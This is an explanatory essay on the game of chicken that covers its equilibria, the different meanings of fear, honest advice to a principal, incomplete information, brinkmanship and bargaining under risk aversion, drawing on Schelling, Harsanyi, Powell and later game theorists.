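# Honest advice and the appearance of recklessness in games of chicken

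## What is the game of chicken, and what counts as honest advice in it?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other yields, and both do worst if both hold firm. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head towards each other along a straight road. Whoever swerves first loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. Political scientists use the game to model nuclear crises and other confrontations in which each side threatens a disaster that neither wants. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove and use it to study how animals compete for territory or food.

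The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the comparison between chicken and nuclear policy famous in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959, reissued 2010). Russell wrote that the governments of East and West had adopted what the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called brinkmanship, and that this was the same sport reckless young men played with cars. He added that people call the game decadent when boys risk their own lives at it, yet each side credits its own statesmen with wisdom and courage when they risk hundreds of millions of lives.

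Russell's complaint was moral, but the game also raises a puzzle about prudence. If everyone knows that one driver is terrified of crashing, the other driver has a reason to keep going straight. If so, an advisor who truthfully tells a cautious government how terrible a war would be might harm that government, and a government that looked slightly mad might do better than a sane one. How much of this is right depends on who hears the advice and what "fear" means, and answering either question requires a game with numerical payoffs.

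### The payoffs and the equilibria

In each cell the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival yields | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Player holds firm** | +1, −1 | −L, −L |

If both players yield, neither gains or loses. A player who yields to a firm rival loses 1, which is the unit for all other payoffs. A player who crashes loses L, which is 10 unless stated otherwise. A player is cautious if its L is above 1, so that it would rather yield than crash, and reckless if its L is below 1, so that it would rather crash.

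The payoffs add up to zero in three of the four cells, where the players are only competing for the prize. They add up to −20 in the crash, which both players want to avoid. Schelling (1960) built his theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* on this mixture of opposed and common interests. He argued that "winning" means gaining by one's own values, which a player can do by accommodation or by avoiding mutual damage as well as by beating somebody.

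A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the row player holds firm and the rival yields. The rival would drop from −1 to −10 by holding firm too, and the row player would drop from +1 to 0 by yielding. In the other, the roles are reversed. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since either player could get +1 instead of 0 by holding firm, and the crash is not one either, since either player could get −1 instead of −10 by yielding.

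There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let q be the probability that the rival holds firm. Then:

- holding firm pays (1 − q) × 1 − q × L on average;
- yielding pays −q on average;
- the gain from holding firm rather than yielding is therefore 1 − qL.

The gain is zero when q equals 1/L, so the player should hold firm below that probability and yield above it. This threshold is the player's critical risk, the crash probability at which both moves are equally good, and it is 10% when L = 10. If both players hold firm with probability 1/L, neither can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. At L = 10, both yield 81% of the time, each player wins 9% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. The wins and losses cancel, so each player expects −0.1, all of it from the crash. A worse crash is better for both players in this equilibrium because they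 hold firm less often. At L = 100, they crash once in ten thousand games and each expects −0.01.

The table alone gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria rather than another. *A Primer on Game Theory*, a W. W. Norton textbook supplement, describes the strategy as doing the opposite of what you expect the other driver to do, and says the winner is the driver who "by bluster, swagger, or past reputation" seems more willing to risk a crash. An extreme way to seem willing is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The outcome therefore depends on each player's resolve, meaning the risk of a crash they will bear before yielding, and on what their rival believes about that resolve.

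### Two games that look similar

People often describe an arms race or a standoff as a prisoner's dilemma when it is chicken, or the reverse. The mistake matters because the two games call for different advice. Two changes to the payoffs in the running example are enough to produce the other games. The numbers below are one player's payoffs.

| | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
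| Both yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player holds firm, rival yields | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Player yields, rival holds firm | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both hold firm | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best reply | the opposite of the rival's move | hold firm, whatever the rival does | the same as the rival's move |
| Equilibria without randomising | one holds firm, one yields | both hold firm | both yield, or both hold firm |

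In the prisoner's dilemma the clash is bad but yielding alone is worse, so each player holds firm whatever the other does, and both end up at −0.5 when they could have had 0. In the stag hunt neither player wants to exploit a peaceful rival, and the only reason to hold firm is the suspicion that the other player will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people also call stag hunts games of "assurance" or "trust".

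Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, use one matrix to represent chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. A player gains h from the aggressive move (h can be negative), loses c if both sides are aggressive, and loses d if only the rival is aggressive. The game is chicken when h lies between 0 and c − d, a stag hunt when h lies between c − d and 0, and a prisoner's dilemma when h exceeds both. In the running table, h = 1, d = 1 and c = L + 1, so the game is chicken when L is greater than 1. Two cautious players are therefore playing chicken, while two reckless players are in a prisoner's dilemma and crash.

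Russell feared that statesmen would one day dread losing face more than nuclear annihilation. In these terms, he was predicting that the loss from yielding would grow until L, which is measured relative to that loss, fell below 1 for both sides. The same test applies to AI developers, whose rivalry is a game of chicken only if each would rather fall behind than share in the disaster.

Moves in chicken are strategic substitutes, meaning that a player becomes less inclined to be firm as the rival becomes more likely to be firm. In the stag hunt they are strategic complements, meaning that the player becomes more inclined to be firm. The gain from firmness in chicken is 1 − 10q, which falls as q rises, while in the stag hunt above it is q − 0.5, which rises. The terms come from the economics of competing companies, where *Multimarket Oligopoly* distinguishes markets by whether one company's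 aggressive play lowers or raises its competitors' marginal profitability. In a conflict, a show of toughness makes a rival back down if moves are substitutes and arm if they are complements, so looking fierce could be shrewd in chicken but disastrous in a stag hunt.

### Three things people call fear

When someone says that a government "fears war", they may mean that it has a large crash loss, that it is averse to risk, or that it thinks war is likely. The distinction matters because an advisor can properly change only some of these.

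The crash loss, L, measures how bad a crash would be for a player. A player with L = 100 has a critical risk of 1%, compared with 10% for a player with L = 10, so the first player yields in many situations where the second would stand firm.

According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautiously calls "a standard view", a rational player prefers the higher expected payoff. This rule is plausible only if the payoffs are utilities, numbers that already reflect how the player ranks gambles. Utilities therefore include any risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles as such, so lowering the expected payoff because the player is nervous counts it twice.

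Suppose a firm worth $11 million gains $1 million if it stands firm and its rival yields, loses $1 million if it yields and its rival stands firm, and loses $10 million in a crash. If it cares only about average dollars, its L is 10. If it is risk averse in the textbook way, so that each doubling of its wealth matters equally, a crash is about 25 times as bad as yielding, a win is worth about 0.9 on the same scale, and its critical risk drops from 10% to under 4%. Risk aversion is already included in L, and slightly in the value of winning, so no further correction is needed.

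Two players with identical payoffs can estimate the crash probability differently because the estimate depends on their beliefs about the rival. With L = 10, holding firm rather than yielding gains 0.5 for a player who puts q at 5%, but loses 1 for a player who puts it at 20%. An onlooker who sees only that a player yielded cannot tell whether the crash loss was large or the estimate was high. The difference matters to the rival, because a player who yielded out of a mistaken belief may not yield next time.

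### What the rival does not know

So far we have assumed that each player knows the other's L. In real confrontations, each side knows its own L and has to guess the other's. Harsanyi (1967) set out the basic model for such situations in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. In Econlib's summary, each player has a type, which consists of the player's possible preferences and the probabilities it places on the other players' types. Each player knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to its rival's.

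In the running game, this gives the mixed equilibrium's 10% a more natural reading, because no player has to choose at random. If one potential rival in ten is reckless and always holds firm, while the other nine are cautious and yield, a player with L = 10 has a 10% chance of meeting a firm rival and is indifferent between holding firm and yielding. If the reckless share is 15%, that player should yield, even though every cautious rival would have yielded.

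Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* uses a richer version of the game, in which each side has a private cost of acting aggressively. Some types of player are aggressive whatever they expect the rival to do, and some are peaceful whatever they expect. In games of substitutes the rest are "opportunistic", meaning they are aggressive towards a peaceful rival and peaceful towards an aggressive one. The cautious player in the running table is opportunistic, because it will take the +1 if it thinks the rival will let it.

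Enough uncertainty about types also gives the game a single equilibrium, which full knowledge cannot do. In that equilibrium, each side is aggressive when its private cost falls below some cutoff. In Baliga and Sjöström's account, the possibility of meeting a diehard makes the most timid opportunists back down. This emboldens the rival's boldest opportunists, which makes a few more of the timid back down, and so on until the process settles. For this to happen, types must be spread out and, in chicken, not too closely correlated. That is a fairly strong condition, so it would be rash to assume that it holds between two governments that have studied each other for decades.

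### Honest to whom?

Honest advice here means that an advisor tells its principal, the player it advises, what it believes about the rival and the consequences of each move, and recommends the move that is best by the principal's own payoffs. Judging moves by the principal's own payoffs follows Schelling's sense of winning. An advisor who dreads war more than the principal does, and deliberately overstates q to get the principal to yield, is dishonest even if its motives are good.

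Honest advice can be to hold firm or to yield, depending on how likely the rival is to hold firm. If the principal has L = 10 and the advisor believes there is a 5% chance of the rival holding firm, the advisor should recommend firmness, which has an expected payoff of 0.45, compared with −0.05 for yielding. At 30%, the advisor should recommend yielding, which has an expected payoff of −0.3, compared with −2.3 for firmness. An advisor who cannot tell whether the chance is 5% or 20% should say so, and add that yielding becomes the better choice above 10%.

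Facts can also change L. A principal who has never looked at casualty estimates may act as if L were 3 and, after reading them, as if it were 10. If q is 20%, the principal holds firm before reading them and yields afterward. This case makes the worry about honest advice plausible, because true information has turned a firm player into a yielding one. But if q really is 20%, the informed player has avoided a bad gamble, and is worse off for knowing the estimates only if the rival's behaviour also changes.

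Advisors often fail this standard in practice. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), reporting research by game theorists at the University of Michigan, points to advisors who talk leaders into ill-advised wars and aides who flatter the boss to get ahead. They fail to be honest with their principals. What an advisor owes the rival is a separate matter, better called candour. An advisor can tell its principal the whole truth and tell the rival nothing, as a lawyer does with a client. Private advice is advice that only the principal hears. Disclosure occurs when the rival learns of that advice, or of the principal's preferences, by any route.

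Speakers cannot always tell one audience something without the other hearing it. Baliga and Sjöström cite a model by Levy and Razin (2004) in which a democratic leader shares the citizens' preferences and would like to inform them privately, but a foreign country hears everything the leader says. Being honest with the citizens therefore means revealing the same information to the foreign country.

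Staying silent towards a rival is also different from lying to one. A cautious player who feigns resolve by acting like a reckless one is trying to deceive the rival. An advisor who privately recommends this may still have told its principal nothing false, since the principal would rather yield than crash and the rival might well believe a bluff. An advisor's commitment never to mislead its principal therefore leaves open whether it will help write the bluff.

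## Does a player known to fear the crash always lose?

In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, if B knows that A dreads the crash more, B holds firm less often, though one might expect B to hold firm and A to yield. Suppose A and B each have a crash loss of L = 10 and hold firm 10% of the time. Now A's loss rises to 100, B's stays at 10, and both players know it. A is indifferent between holding firm and yielding only if B holds firm 1% of the time, so in the new mixed equilibrium B's rate falls from 10% to 1%. A still holds firm 10% of the time, because that keeps B indifferent, and B's payoffs have not changed.

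The frightened player, A, now wins 9.9% of the games, up from 9%, while B wins 0.9%, down from 9%. A's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.01, even though a crash is now ten times as bad for it. B's expected payoff stays at −0.1.

Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, prove a general version of this result. It applies to any player who prefers the rival to make one particular move whatever the player does, and in chicken everyone prefers a rival who yields. In a mixed equilibrium, such a player's average material payoff rises with its risk aversion, because the rival has to make the riskier move more attractive to keep the player willing to choose it. Suppose the $11 million firm, whose risk aversion cut its critical risk from 10% to under 4%, plays a rival that faces the same sums and cares only about average dollars.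 If the firm also cares only about average dollars, it loses $100,000 a game on average. But if it is risk averse, the rival must hold firm about 3.6% of the time, and the firm gains about $27,000 a game on average.

Few people would expect this to happen. A's extra fear doesn't change A's own behaviour. Only B adjusts, even though B is indifferent and has no reason of its own to hold firm less often. The equilibrium is also unstable, because a small departure from it moves the players towards the equilibrium in which the frightened player yields. If B still holds firm 10% of the time after A's loss rises to 100, A does worse by 9 on average by holding firm than by yielding, so A yields. Once B notices that A holds firm less than 10% of the time, B does best to hold firm always, which gives A even more reason to yield.

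Engelmann and Steiner assume that players use the mixed equilibrium whenever one exists. They cite Strobel (2001), who studies players who settle into an equilibrium without randomising. Strobel finds that in chicken, if the more successful attitudes to risk spread through a population, players become increasingly fond of risk.

### Who yields when both know the payoffs

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between the two equilibria without randomising. For each equilibrium, they calculate what each player would lose by departing from it alone, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer one to rely on when each player is unsure which equilibrium the other has in mind.

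In the equilibrium where A yields and B holds firm, A would lose L_A − 1 by holding firm too, and B would lose 1 by yielding, so the product of the losses is L_A − 1. In the equilibrium where the roles are reversed, the product is L_B − 1. The equilibrium with the larger product is selected, so the player with the larger L yields. With L_A = 100 and L_B = 10, the products are 99 and 9, so A yields. A will yield if it suspects even a 1% chance that B will hold firm, while B can tolerate a chance of up to 10% that A will.

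Taken literally, the criterion implies that a player with L = 10.1 would always yield to a player with L = 10, which is hard to believe. Experiments with the volunteer's dilemma, a game closely related to chicken, give a better idea of how strongly the player with the higher L tends to yield. In that game, both players want some job done and one volunteer is enough. A volunteer loses K, and if nobody volunteers, each player loses a benefit V. Volunteering corresponds to yielding, and L equals V divided by K. The one difference from chicken is that a volunteer loses K even if the other player volunteers too.

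In *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2019), Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues reanalysed data that Diekmann published in 1993 and ran new games with students at Chuo University in Tokyo. The table gives the six two-player games, with payoffs converted into L. Each pair of figures lists the more cautious player first.

| Game | L | Share yielding in the mixed equilibrium | Share who yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
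| Diekmann 1 | 2.5 and 2 | 50% and 60% | 67% and 45% |
| Diekmann 2 | 10 and 2 | 50% and 90% | 95% and 19% |
| Diekmann 3 | 5 and 1.25 | 20% and 80% | 84% and 7% |
| Chuo 1 | 3 and 2.5 | 60% and 67% | 80% and 40% |
| Chuo 2 | 3 and 1.5 | 33% and 67% | 87% and 13% |
| Chuo 3 | 1.75 and 1.5 | 33% and 43% | 33% and 47% |

In five of the six games, the player with the larger L yielded more often, usually by a wide margin. The mixed equilibrium predicts the opposite. The exception is the last game, where the crash was not much worse than yielding for either player. That game had only 15 pairs, and the gap between the players was two people. Diekmann's participants also never played against each other. Each made a single decision in an assigned role, which is a weaker test than a real encounter.

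Kawagoe and colleagues do not take this result as support for risk dominance. In a five-player version, risk dominance again predicts that the player with the larger L will volunteer, but that player volunteered less often than the others (30% against 56%). The model that fitted best was quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better move but sometimes make mistakes, more often when little is at stake, and allow for the mistakes of others. As mistakes become rare, this model generally leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-move games. The model seems about right for chicken, in that a larger L makes yielding much more likely but not certain.

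The experiments also show that a rival can more easily exploit a player's fear of disaster when the player's loss from giving way is small by comparison. In all three of Diekmann's games, both players would lose the same 100 points in the disaster, and the players who gave way were those who lost little by doing so. In the first Chuo game, the player who stood to lose 1,000 yen from the disaster yielded half as often as the player who stood to lose 600, because volunteering cost the first player 400 yen and the second only 200. A government that dreads war but would find surrender nearly as terrible is hard to push around, because its L is small however many casualties it expects.

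### Simulated players who hate losses

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated chicken with the same payoffs as the running table at L = 10. Some agents represented AI systems and maximised average payoff. Others represented people and followed prospect theory, a model from psychology in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. Some of these loss-averse agents knew the payoffs from the start, while others had to learn by playing.

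Loss aversion makes a player more cautious but not necessarily a pushover, because it makes yielding hurt more as well as crashing. With the paper's settings (a reference point of zero and undistorted probabilities), the critical risk falls from 10% to about 6%. That drop is much smaller than the factor of 2.25 would produce if it applied only to the crash.

When two of the loss-averse agents that knew the payoffs played each other, they crashed every time. Each worked out the rival's best reply to each of its own moves, concluded that a rational rival would yield to firmness, and so held firm. Neither considered that the other might be reasoning the same way. Against agents that were still learning, the same stubbornness worked very well, because the learners had to adapt to an opponent that never yielded.

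Results are mixed when both players are learners. In one-off games, the loss-averse learner beat the payoff-maximising AI under two of the three rules for setting the reference point. In repeated games, where learners could remember the last two rounds, two learners mostly ended up with payoffs near zero, also under two of the three rules. Waldner and colleagues report that the AI had no clear advantage over the loss-averse learner.

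This is only weak evidence about known fear. The learners responded to what their rivals did and had no information about what their rivals felt, so none could exploit a reputation for timidity. Waldner and colleagues also say that they do not offer a predictive model of human behaviour. Still, the simulations suggest that a player who dislikes losses does not necessarily lose, and that expecting the other side to be sensible can be more dangerous than being fearless.

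### When each side has to guess

Fear has a different effect when neither player knows the other's L. Suppose each player is independently reckless with probability 15% and otherwise has L = 10, and everyone knows these odds.

Reckless players hold firm, while cautious ones yield because the 15% chance that their opponent is reckless is above their critical risk. If A is cautious, it loses 1 when B is reckless and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of −0.15, compared with −0.65 from holding firm. The players crash only if both are reckless, which happens 2.25% of the time.

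Now suppose B learns that A is cautious, but A learns nothing about B. A still yields, because there is a 15% chance that B is reckless. B can work this out, so every type of B holds firm, including the cautious ones who would have yielded before. A is as afraid as before and makes the same move, but it now gets −1 for certain, which is 0.85 worse, because of what B knows.

This disclosure does not make a crash less likely. Suppose B always learns before play whether A is cautious or reckless. In the 85% of cases where A is cautious, A yields and there is no crash. In the other 15%, a cautious B yields to the reckless A and a reckless B crashes into it, so the overall probability of a crash is still 15% of 15%, or 2.25%. Disclosure leaves a cautious A 0.85 worse off and a cautious B an average of 0.85 better off, while reckless players do as well as before.

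The advantage reverses if everyone knows that B is cautious and only A's type is in doubt. B then faces at least a 15% chance of a firm rival and therefore yields. A cautious A can predict this, so it holds firm and gets +1 without having said or done anything to look reckless. The table gives the payoffs of a cautious A in each case.

| What the players know | What happens | Cautious A's expected payoff |
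|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's type | Cautious players yield, reckless ones hold firm | −0.15 |
| Only A's caution is known | A yields, every B holds firm | −1 |
| Only B's caution is known | B yields, every A holds firm | +1 |
| Both players' caution is known | Ordinary chicken, with nothing to settle who yields | +1 or −1, or −0.1 if both randomise |

So a player is at a disadvantage when only their fear is known. Two equally cautious players who know everything about each other are playing the original game, where either could win.

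Baliga and Sjöström (2011) remark in *The Hobbesian Trap* that when moves are strategic substitutes, uncertainty can promote peace "by keeping greed in check". The 15% example is a simple case. When neither player knows the other's type, two cautious players both yield and keep what they have, because neither will risk a crash. If B knows that A is cautious, B takes the prize.

Known caution guarantees A's defeat only if the reckless share is larger than A's critical risk. Suppose only 5% of possible rivals are reckless and everyone knows that A is cautious. There is still an equilibrium in which A yields and every B holds firm, but there is another in which A holds firm and the cautious 95% of rivals yield, which gives A an expected payoff of 0.45. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find the same thing in a richer model. When only one side's type is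 uncertain, there can be several equilibria, and in one of them the player whose type is known is aggressive while the other backs down unless it is a diehard. The more A fears the crash, the smaller the reckless share needed to guarantee A's defeat. With L = 10 the share must be above 10%, and with L = 100 it need only be above 1%, so almost any doubt about the rival is enough to make a very fearful player yield.

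### When fear raises the price of yielding

So far, a player who yields to a firm rival has lost 1, no matter how frightened that player is. In many disputes the rival chooses how much to demand, and it will demand more from a player who is desperate to avoid a fight. The 2019 paper by Baliga and Sjöström adds this to the game. Two countries share a territory, and each can leave the other alone or make an irrevocable claim to a larger share. If only one makes a claim, the other can concede or fight. If both make claims, they fight. As in their other models, only each side knows how much it would lose by acting aggressively.

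A country's best claim is the largest one its rival would accept rather than fight. Suppose the two are equally strong, striking first gives no advantage, and the value of land is the square root of the share held, so all of it is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. A fight is then worth 0.5 on average, minus the harm it does to the country. If that harm is 0.1, a country will accept any share worth at least 0.4, which is 16% of the land, so its rival can demand 84%. The rival can demand 96% if the harm is 0.3, and all of the land if it is 0.5.

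A higher cost of fighting therefore makes a successful claim more valuable. At first, it does not make claiming any riskier relative to staying passive. A passive country that faces a claim has to concede until it is no better off than it would be in a fight, so a higher cost hurts it as much as it hurts a country that answers with a claim of its own. Both countries then make claims more often, and fights become more likely. Once the cost passes 0.5, the passive country is already conceding everything, so any further increase only deters claims, and fights become less likely. With a first-mover advantage, the turning point comes when the cost and the advantage add up to 0.5.

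Baliga and Sjöström's result bears on the idea that mutual fear keeps the peace. In the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, a worse crash always makes crashes rarer, but the prize in that game is fixed. They suggest that their result may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. For example, Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war. The example fits, but it only illustrates the model, which they do not test on data.

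By the same logic, a country has two reasons to reduce the harm it would suffer in a conflict, for instance by building missile defences. It becomes less afraid to make claims, and its rival gains less from making them because the country will concede less. An earlier version, Baliga and Sjöström (2017), adds that a country can benefit from handing decisions to somebody less averse to conflict, for similar reasons.

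Caring more about the stakes can make a player more willing to yield. A country that builds settlements on disputed land has more to lose if a war costs it all the land, so it becomes readier to give up part of the land to avoid one. In the model, the settlements therefore invite the challenge that this show of determination seems meant to discourage.

### Risk aversion at the bargaining table

Economists had an older version of the claim that the fearful player loses. In John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, two people divide something so as to maximise the product of their gains in utility over what they would get without a deal. If two risk-neutral people divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree, each takes $50. If one of them is instead risk averse, with utility equal to the square root of the money, that person gets about $33 and the other about $67. Engelmann and Steiner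 explain that a risk-averse bargainer is in a weaker position because the risk of no agreement is more threatening to them.

That conclusion holds when the agreement itself is safe. Roth and Rothblum's *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982) examines agreements that are themselves gambles and might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A player who dislikes risk will sign such an agreement only if better terms compensate it for the risk. Suppose somebody offers the $11 million firm a venture with a 10% chance of losing $10 million. If the firm cares only about average dollars, it needs a gain of at least $1.1 million in the other 90% of cases. If it is as risk averse as before, it needs about $3.4 million.

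So it matters whether the danger comes from refusing the deal or from accepting it. A cautious government bargaining under the threat of war is like the person who got $33, because the outcome it fears follows disagreement. When an ally asks a cautious government to join a dangerous expedition, the danger comes from agreeing, so the government's known reluctance should get it better terms. Chicken is mostly like the first case, since a player can always escape the danger by giving way.

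Fear also seems to help in some contests of endurance. Osborne studied bargaining as a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give in and neither is sure what the other is like. He found that when one player becomes more risk averse, the opponent may be worse off, the opposite of what happens in Nash's solution when the agreements are safe. The reason is probably close to the one in the mixed equilibrium, since each side must be ready enough to concede that the other stays willing to wait. If so, the result deserves some of the same suspicion. Osborne also found that a player may want to act in a way that makes it look more risk averse than it is, the reverse of feigning resolve.

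## How does brinkmanship turn fear into bargaining power?

A cautious player's threat to crash on purpose is hard to believe. With L = 10, the player would lose 10 by crashing and only 1 by backing down, so a rival who knows this will expect it to back down. Nuclear strategists faced the same problem in the 1950s. At first, American planners could threaten a massive first strike, which would have caused 600 million casualties by one rough estimate reported in an essay in The India Forum (2025). As the Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces, the threat stopped being believable because carrying it out would now destroy both sides.

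Schelling wrote about the problem for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. He argued that a player can remove its own ability to yield, or it can threaten a risk of disaster instead of the disaster itself.

### Removing the option to yield

A driver can win by giving up the option to swerve, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided that the rival sees it. The rival then has to choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), and swerves.

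A driver in a game of chicken can throw away the steering wheel, and governments have their own ways to make yielding harder. Schelling's examples include stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path of advance, making it a matter of national honour to carry out a threat, and giving the weapons to whichever ally is most resolute. He also points out that a country's readiness to fight a limited war can weaken its threat of massive retaliation, because it leaves the country a less drastic option.

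Cutting communication can have the same effect. A driver who announces over the radio that she is going straight and then switches it off cannot hear counter-threats or pleas. But if her rival's radio is off too, the rival never hears the announcement, and her commitment makes a crash more likely without making the rival more willing to swerve.

Even a visible commitment fails if the rival is unwilling or unable to yield. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, for example, they crash. Suppose a player gains 1 if the rival yields, loses L = 10 in a crash, and is certain to lose 1 if it doesn't commit. If the rival fails to yield with probability r, the average payoff from committing is (1 − r) − 10r, which is better than −1 only if r is below about 18%.

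### Threatening a risk

Schelling called his second answer "the threat that leaves something to chance". *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, winter 2022–23) recounts his illustration of it. Two mountaineers stand chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But either can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, which creates some chance that both will fall by accident.

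How much of this a player will put up with depends on its crash loss. Suppose the rival is already holding firm, and the player can either yield or take a step that causes a crash with probability p and otherwise makes the rival yield. Then:

- yielding pays −1;
- taking the step pays (1 − p) × 1 − p × L on average;
- the two are equal when p = 2/(1 + L).

The player's critical risk in a brinkmanship contest is about 18% when L = 10 and about 2% when L = 100. The figure for L = 10 is higher than the 10% in the original game because a player who yielded there lost nothing if the rival yielded too. Here the rival is already holding firm, so a player who yields is certain to lose 1.

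Suppose A has L = 100, B has L = 10, and B can take an action that has a 5% chance of ending in a crash. B expects 0.45 from running that risk, which is better than the −1 it gets from yielding, so its threat is credible. A expects −4.05 from the same risk and prefers to yield. B is cautious and would never crash on purpose. It has bargaining power because A fears a crash more than B does.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We Haven’t Got But One More Day*, define brinkmanship as creating a risk high enough to deter the adversary but low enough to be acceptable to oneself. In this example, any risk between 2% and 18% meets both conditions. If both players had L = 10, no risk would, because any risk that made A yield would also make B yield.

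If both players knew all this, A would yield before B did anything dangerous, and there would be no crisis. This doesn't explain why states sometimes climb several steps towards a war that neither wants. The usual explanation is that neither side knows how much risk the other will bear. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, put this uncertainty into a formal model of nuclear crises to give resolve and critical risk a firmer basis.

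### A contest with private information

To see the effect of uncertainty with the running payoffs, suppose each player has a 5% chance of being reckless, in which case it never yields, and otherwise has L = 10. A crisis has begun, the danger of a crash builds gradually, and either player can end the crisis at any time by yielding.

Compared with yielding, a cautious player loses 9 more in a crash and gains 2 more if the rival yields first. It will therefore accept another 1% of crash risk only if the rival has at least about a 4.5% chance of yielding in the meantime. In equilibrium, each player yields at exactly that rate, so the longer a player stays in, the more likely it seems to be reckless. By the time the accumulated risk reaches about 49%, any player still in the contest must be reckless.

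Few contests last that long, but the overall chance of a crash is about 10%, compared with 1% when the same cautious players play the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken. Cautious players expect a payoff of −1, the same as if they had yielded at the start.

If A's loss from a crash rises to 100, A loses 99 more by crashing than by yielding, so B would have to yield eleven times as fast for A to find staying worthwhile. At that pace, once the accumulated risk of a crash reached about 6%, any B still in the contest would have to be reckless, and any cautious A would give up. A cautious B would rather wait for that moment than yield just before it. The two sides' strategies are therefore consistent only if nearly all the cautious As have already dropped out, so A yields at the very start 93% of the time. A cautious B expects a payoff of 0.87, and the players crash only about once in 300 games.

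The frightened player did better in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, but here it does much worse. The only change to what the players know is that each now sees a 5% chance that the other is reckless. Brinkmanship is most dangerous when the players are equally afraid, because neither has a reason to give way first.

### Whether a more dangerous ladder matters

In this game, the chance of a crash doesn't depend on how quickly the danger builds up. If the danger grows by about 1% a day, two equal players with L = 10 can last at most 67 days before both have shown themselves to be reckless. At 5% a day, they can last at most 13 days. In both cases, the accumulated risk at that point is 49%, and the overall chance of a crash is about 10%. The players are choosing how much risk to bear, so they stop sooner when each day is more dangerous.

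This neutrality suggests that safer warning systems or better control of weapons would not by themselves make crises safer, because both sides would respond by holding out longer. But the result depends on strong conditions. The steps have to be small, since players cannot finely adjust how much risk they take if the first step carries a 25% risk. The risk of a crash has to be the only drawback of staying in. And both players have to know how dangerous each step is, because a fault nobody has noticed adds to the risk without making anyone stop sooner.

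### Does the more resolved side win?

In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) call brinkmanship crises "contests of nerves" and cite Nalebuff's 1986 escalation game as a seminal example. They prove that in every such contest, players with more resolve take greater risks and do better on average, regardless of how the bargaining works or whether anyone bluffs.

The reasoning does not depend on the game's particular rules. Suppose a player would lose either L = 5 or L = 10 in a crash, and the rival cannot tell which. The L = 5 type can copy whatever the L = 10 type does. The rival will then behave the same way and the risk of a crash will be the same, but the L = 5 type loses less in a crash, so it cannot do worse than the L = 10 type. And whenever the L = 10 type would accept some extra risk for a better chance of winning, the L = 5 type would too.

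Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, seems to contradict this. In his model, two states take turns bargaining, and neither is sure of the other's resolve. He finds that the more resolute state may not prevail, and that greater resolve may lower a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff.

The two results probably compare different things. Kenkel and Schram compare types that the rival cannot tell apart and so treats alike. If the rival knows that a state's resolve has changed, it may change its own behaviour, which can cancel the advantage. For example, in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, B held firm less often once it knew that A's loss had risen from 10 to 100. Kenkel and Schram add that their result also holds in every model in Powell's 1990 book that has probabilistic escalation, which fits this reading.

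Powell also finds that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis. In the 15% example from the previous section, two cautious players who yield while unsure about each other might both hold firm once that doubt is gone.

Kenkel and Schram think that many real crises are "contests of capabilities" rather than contests of nerves. Western governments that send weapons to Ukraine accept some risk of a wider war, but they do it mainly to help Ukraine fight, not to frighten Russia. In such contests, risky actions also have direct costs, which may depend on a state's resolve.

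They illustrate the difference with a defender who can no longer prevent a challenge and must choose a response. The cautious response carries a 5% risk of war and otherwise secures 40% of what is in dispute. The bold response carries a 20% risk and otherwise secures 75%. The table gives the defender's expected payoff from each.

| Type of contest | Defender | 5% risk | 20% risk | Better choice |
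|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerves | Less resolved (war is worth −2) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 5% risk |
| Nerves | More resolved (war is worth −1) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 20% risk |
| Capabilities | Less resolved (war is worth −0.3) | −0.085 | 0.04 | 20% risk |
| Capabilities | More resolved (war is worth −0.1) | 0.275 | 0.18 | 5% risk |

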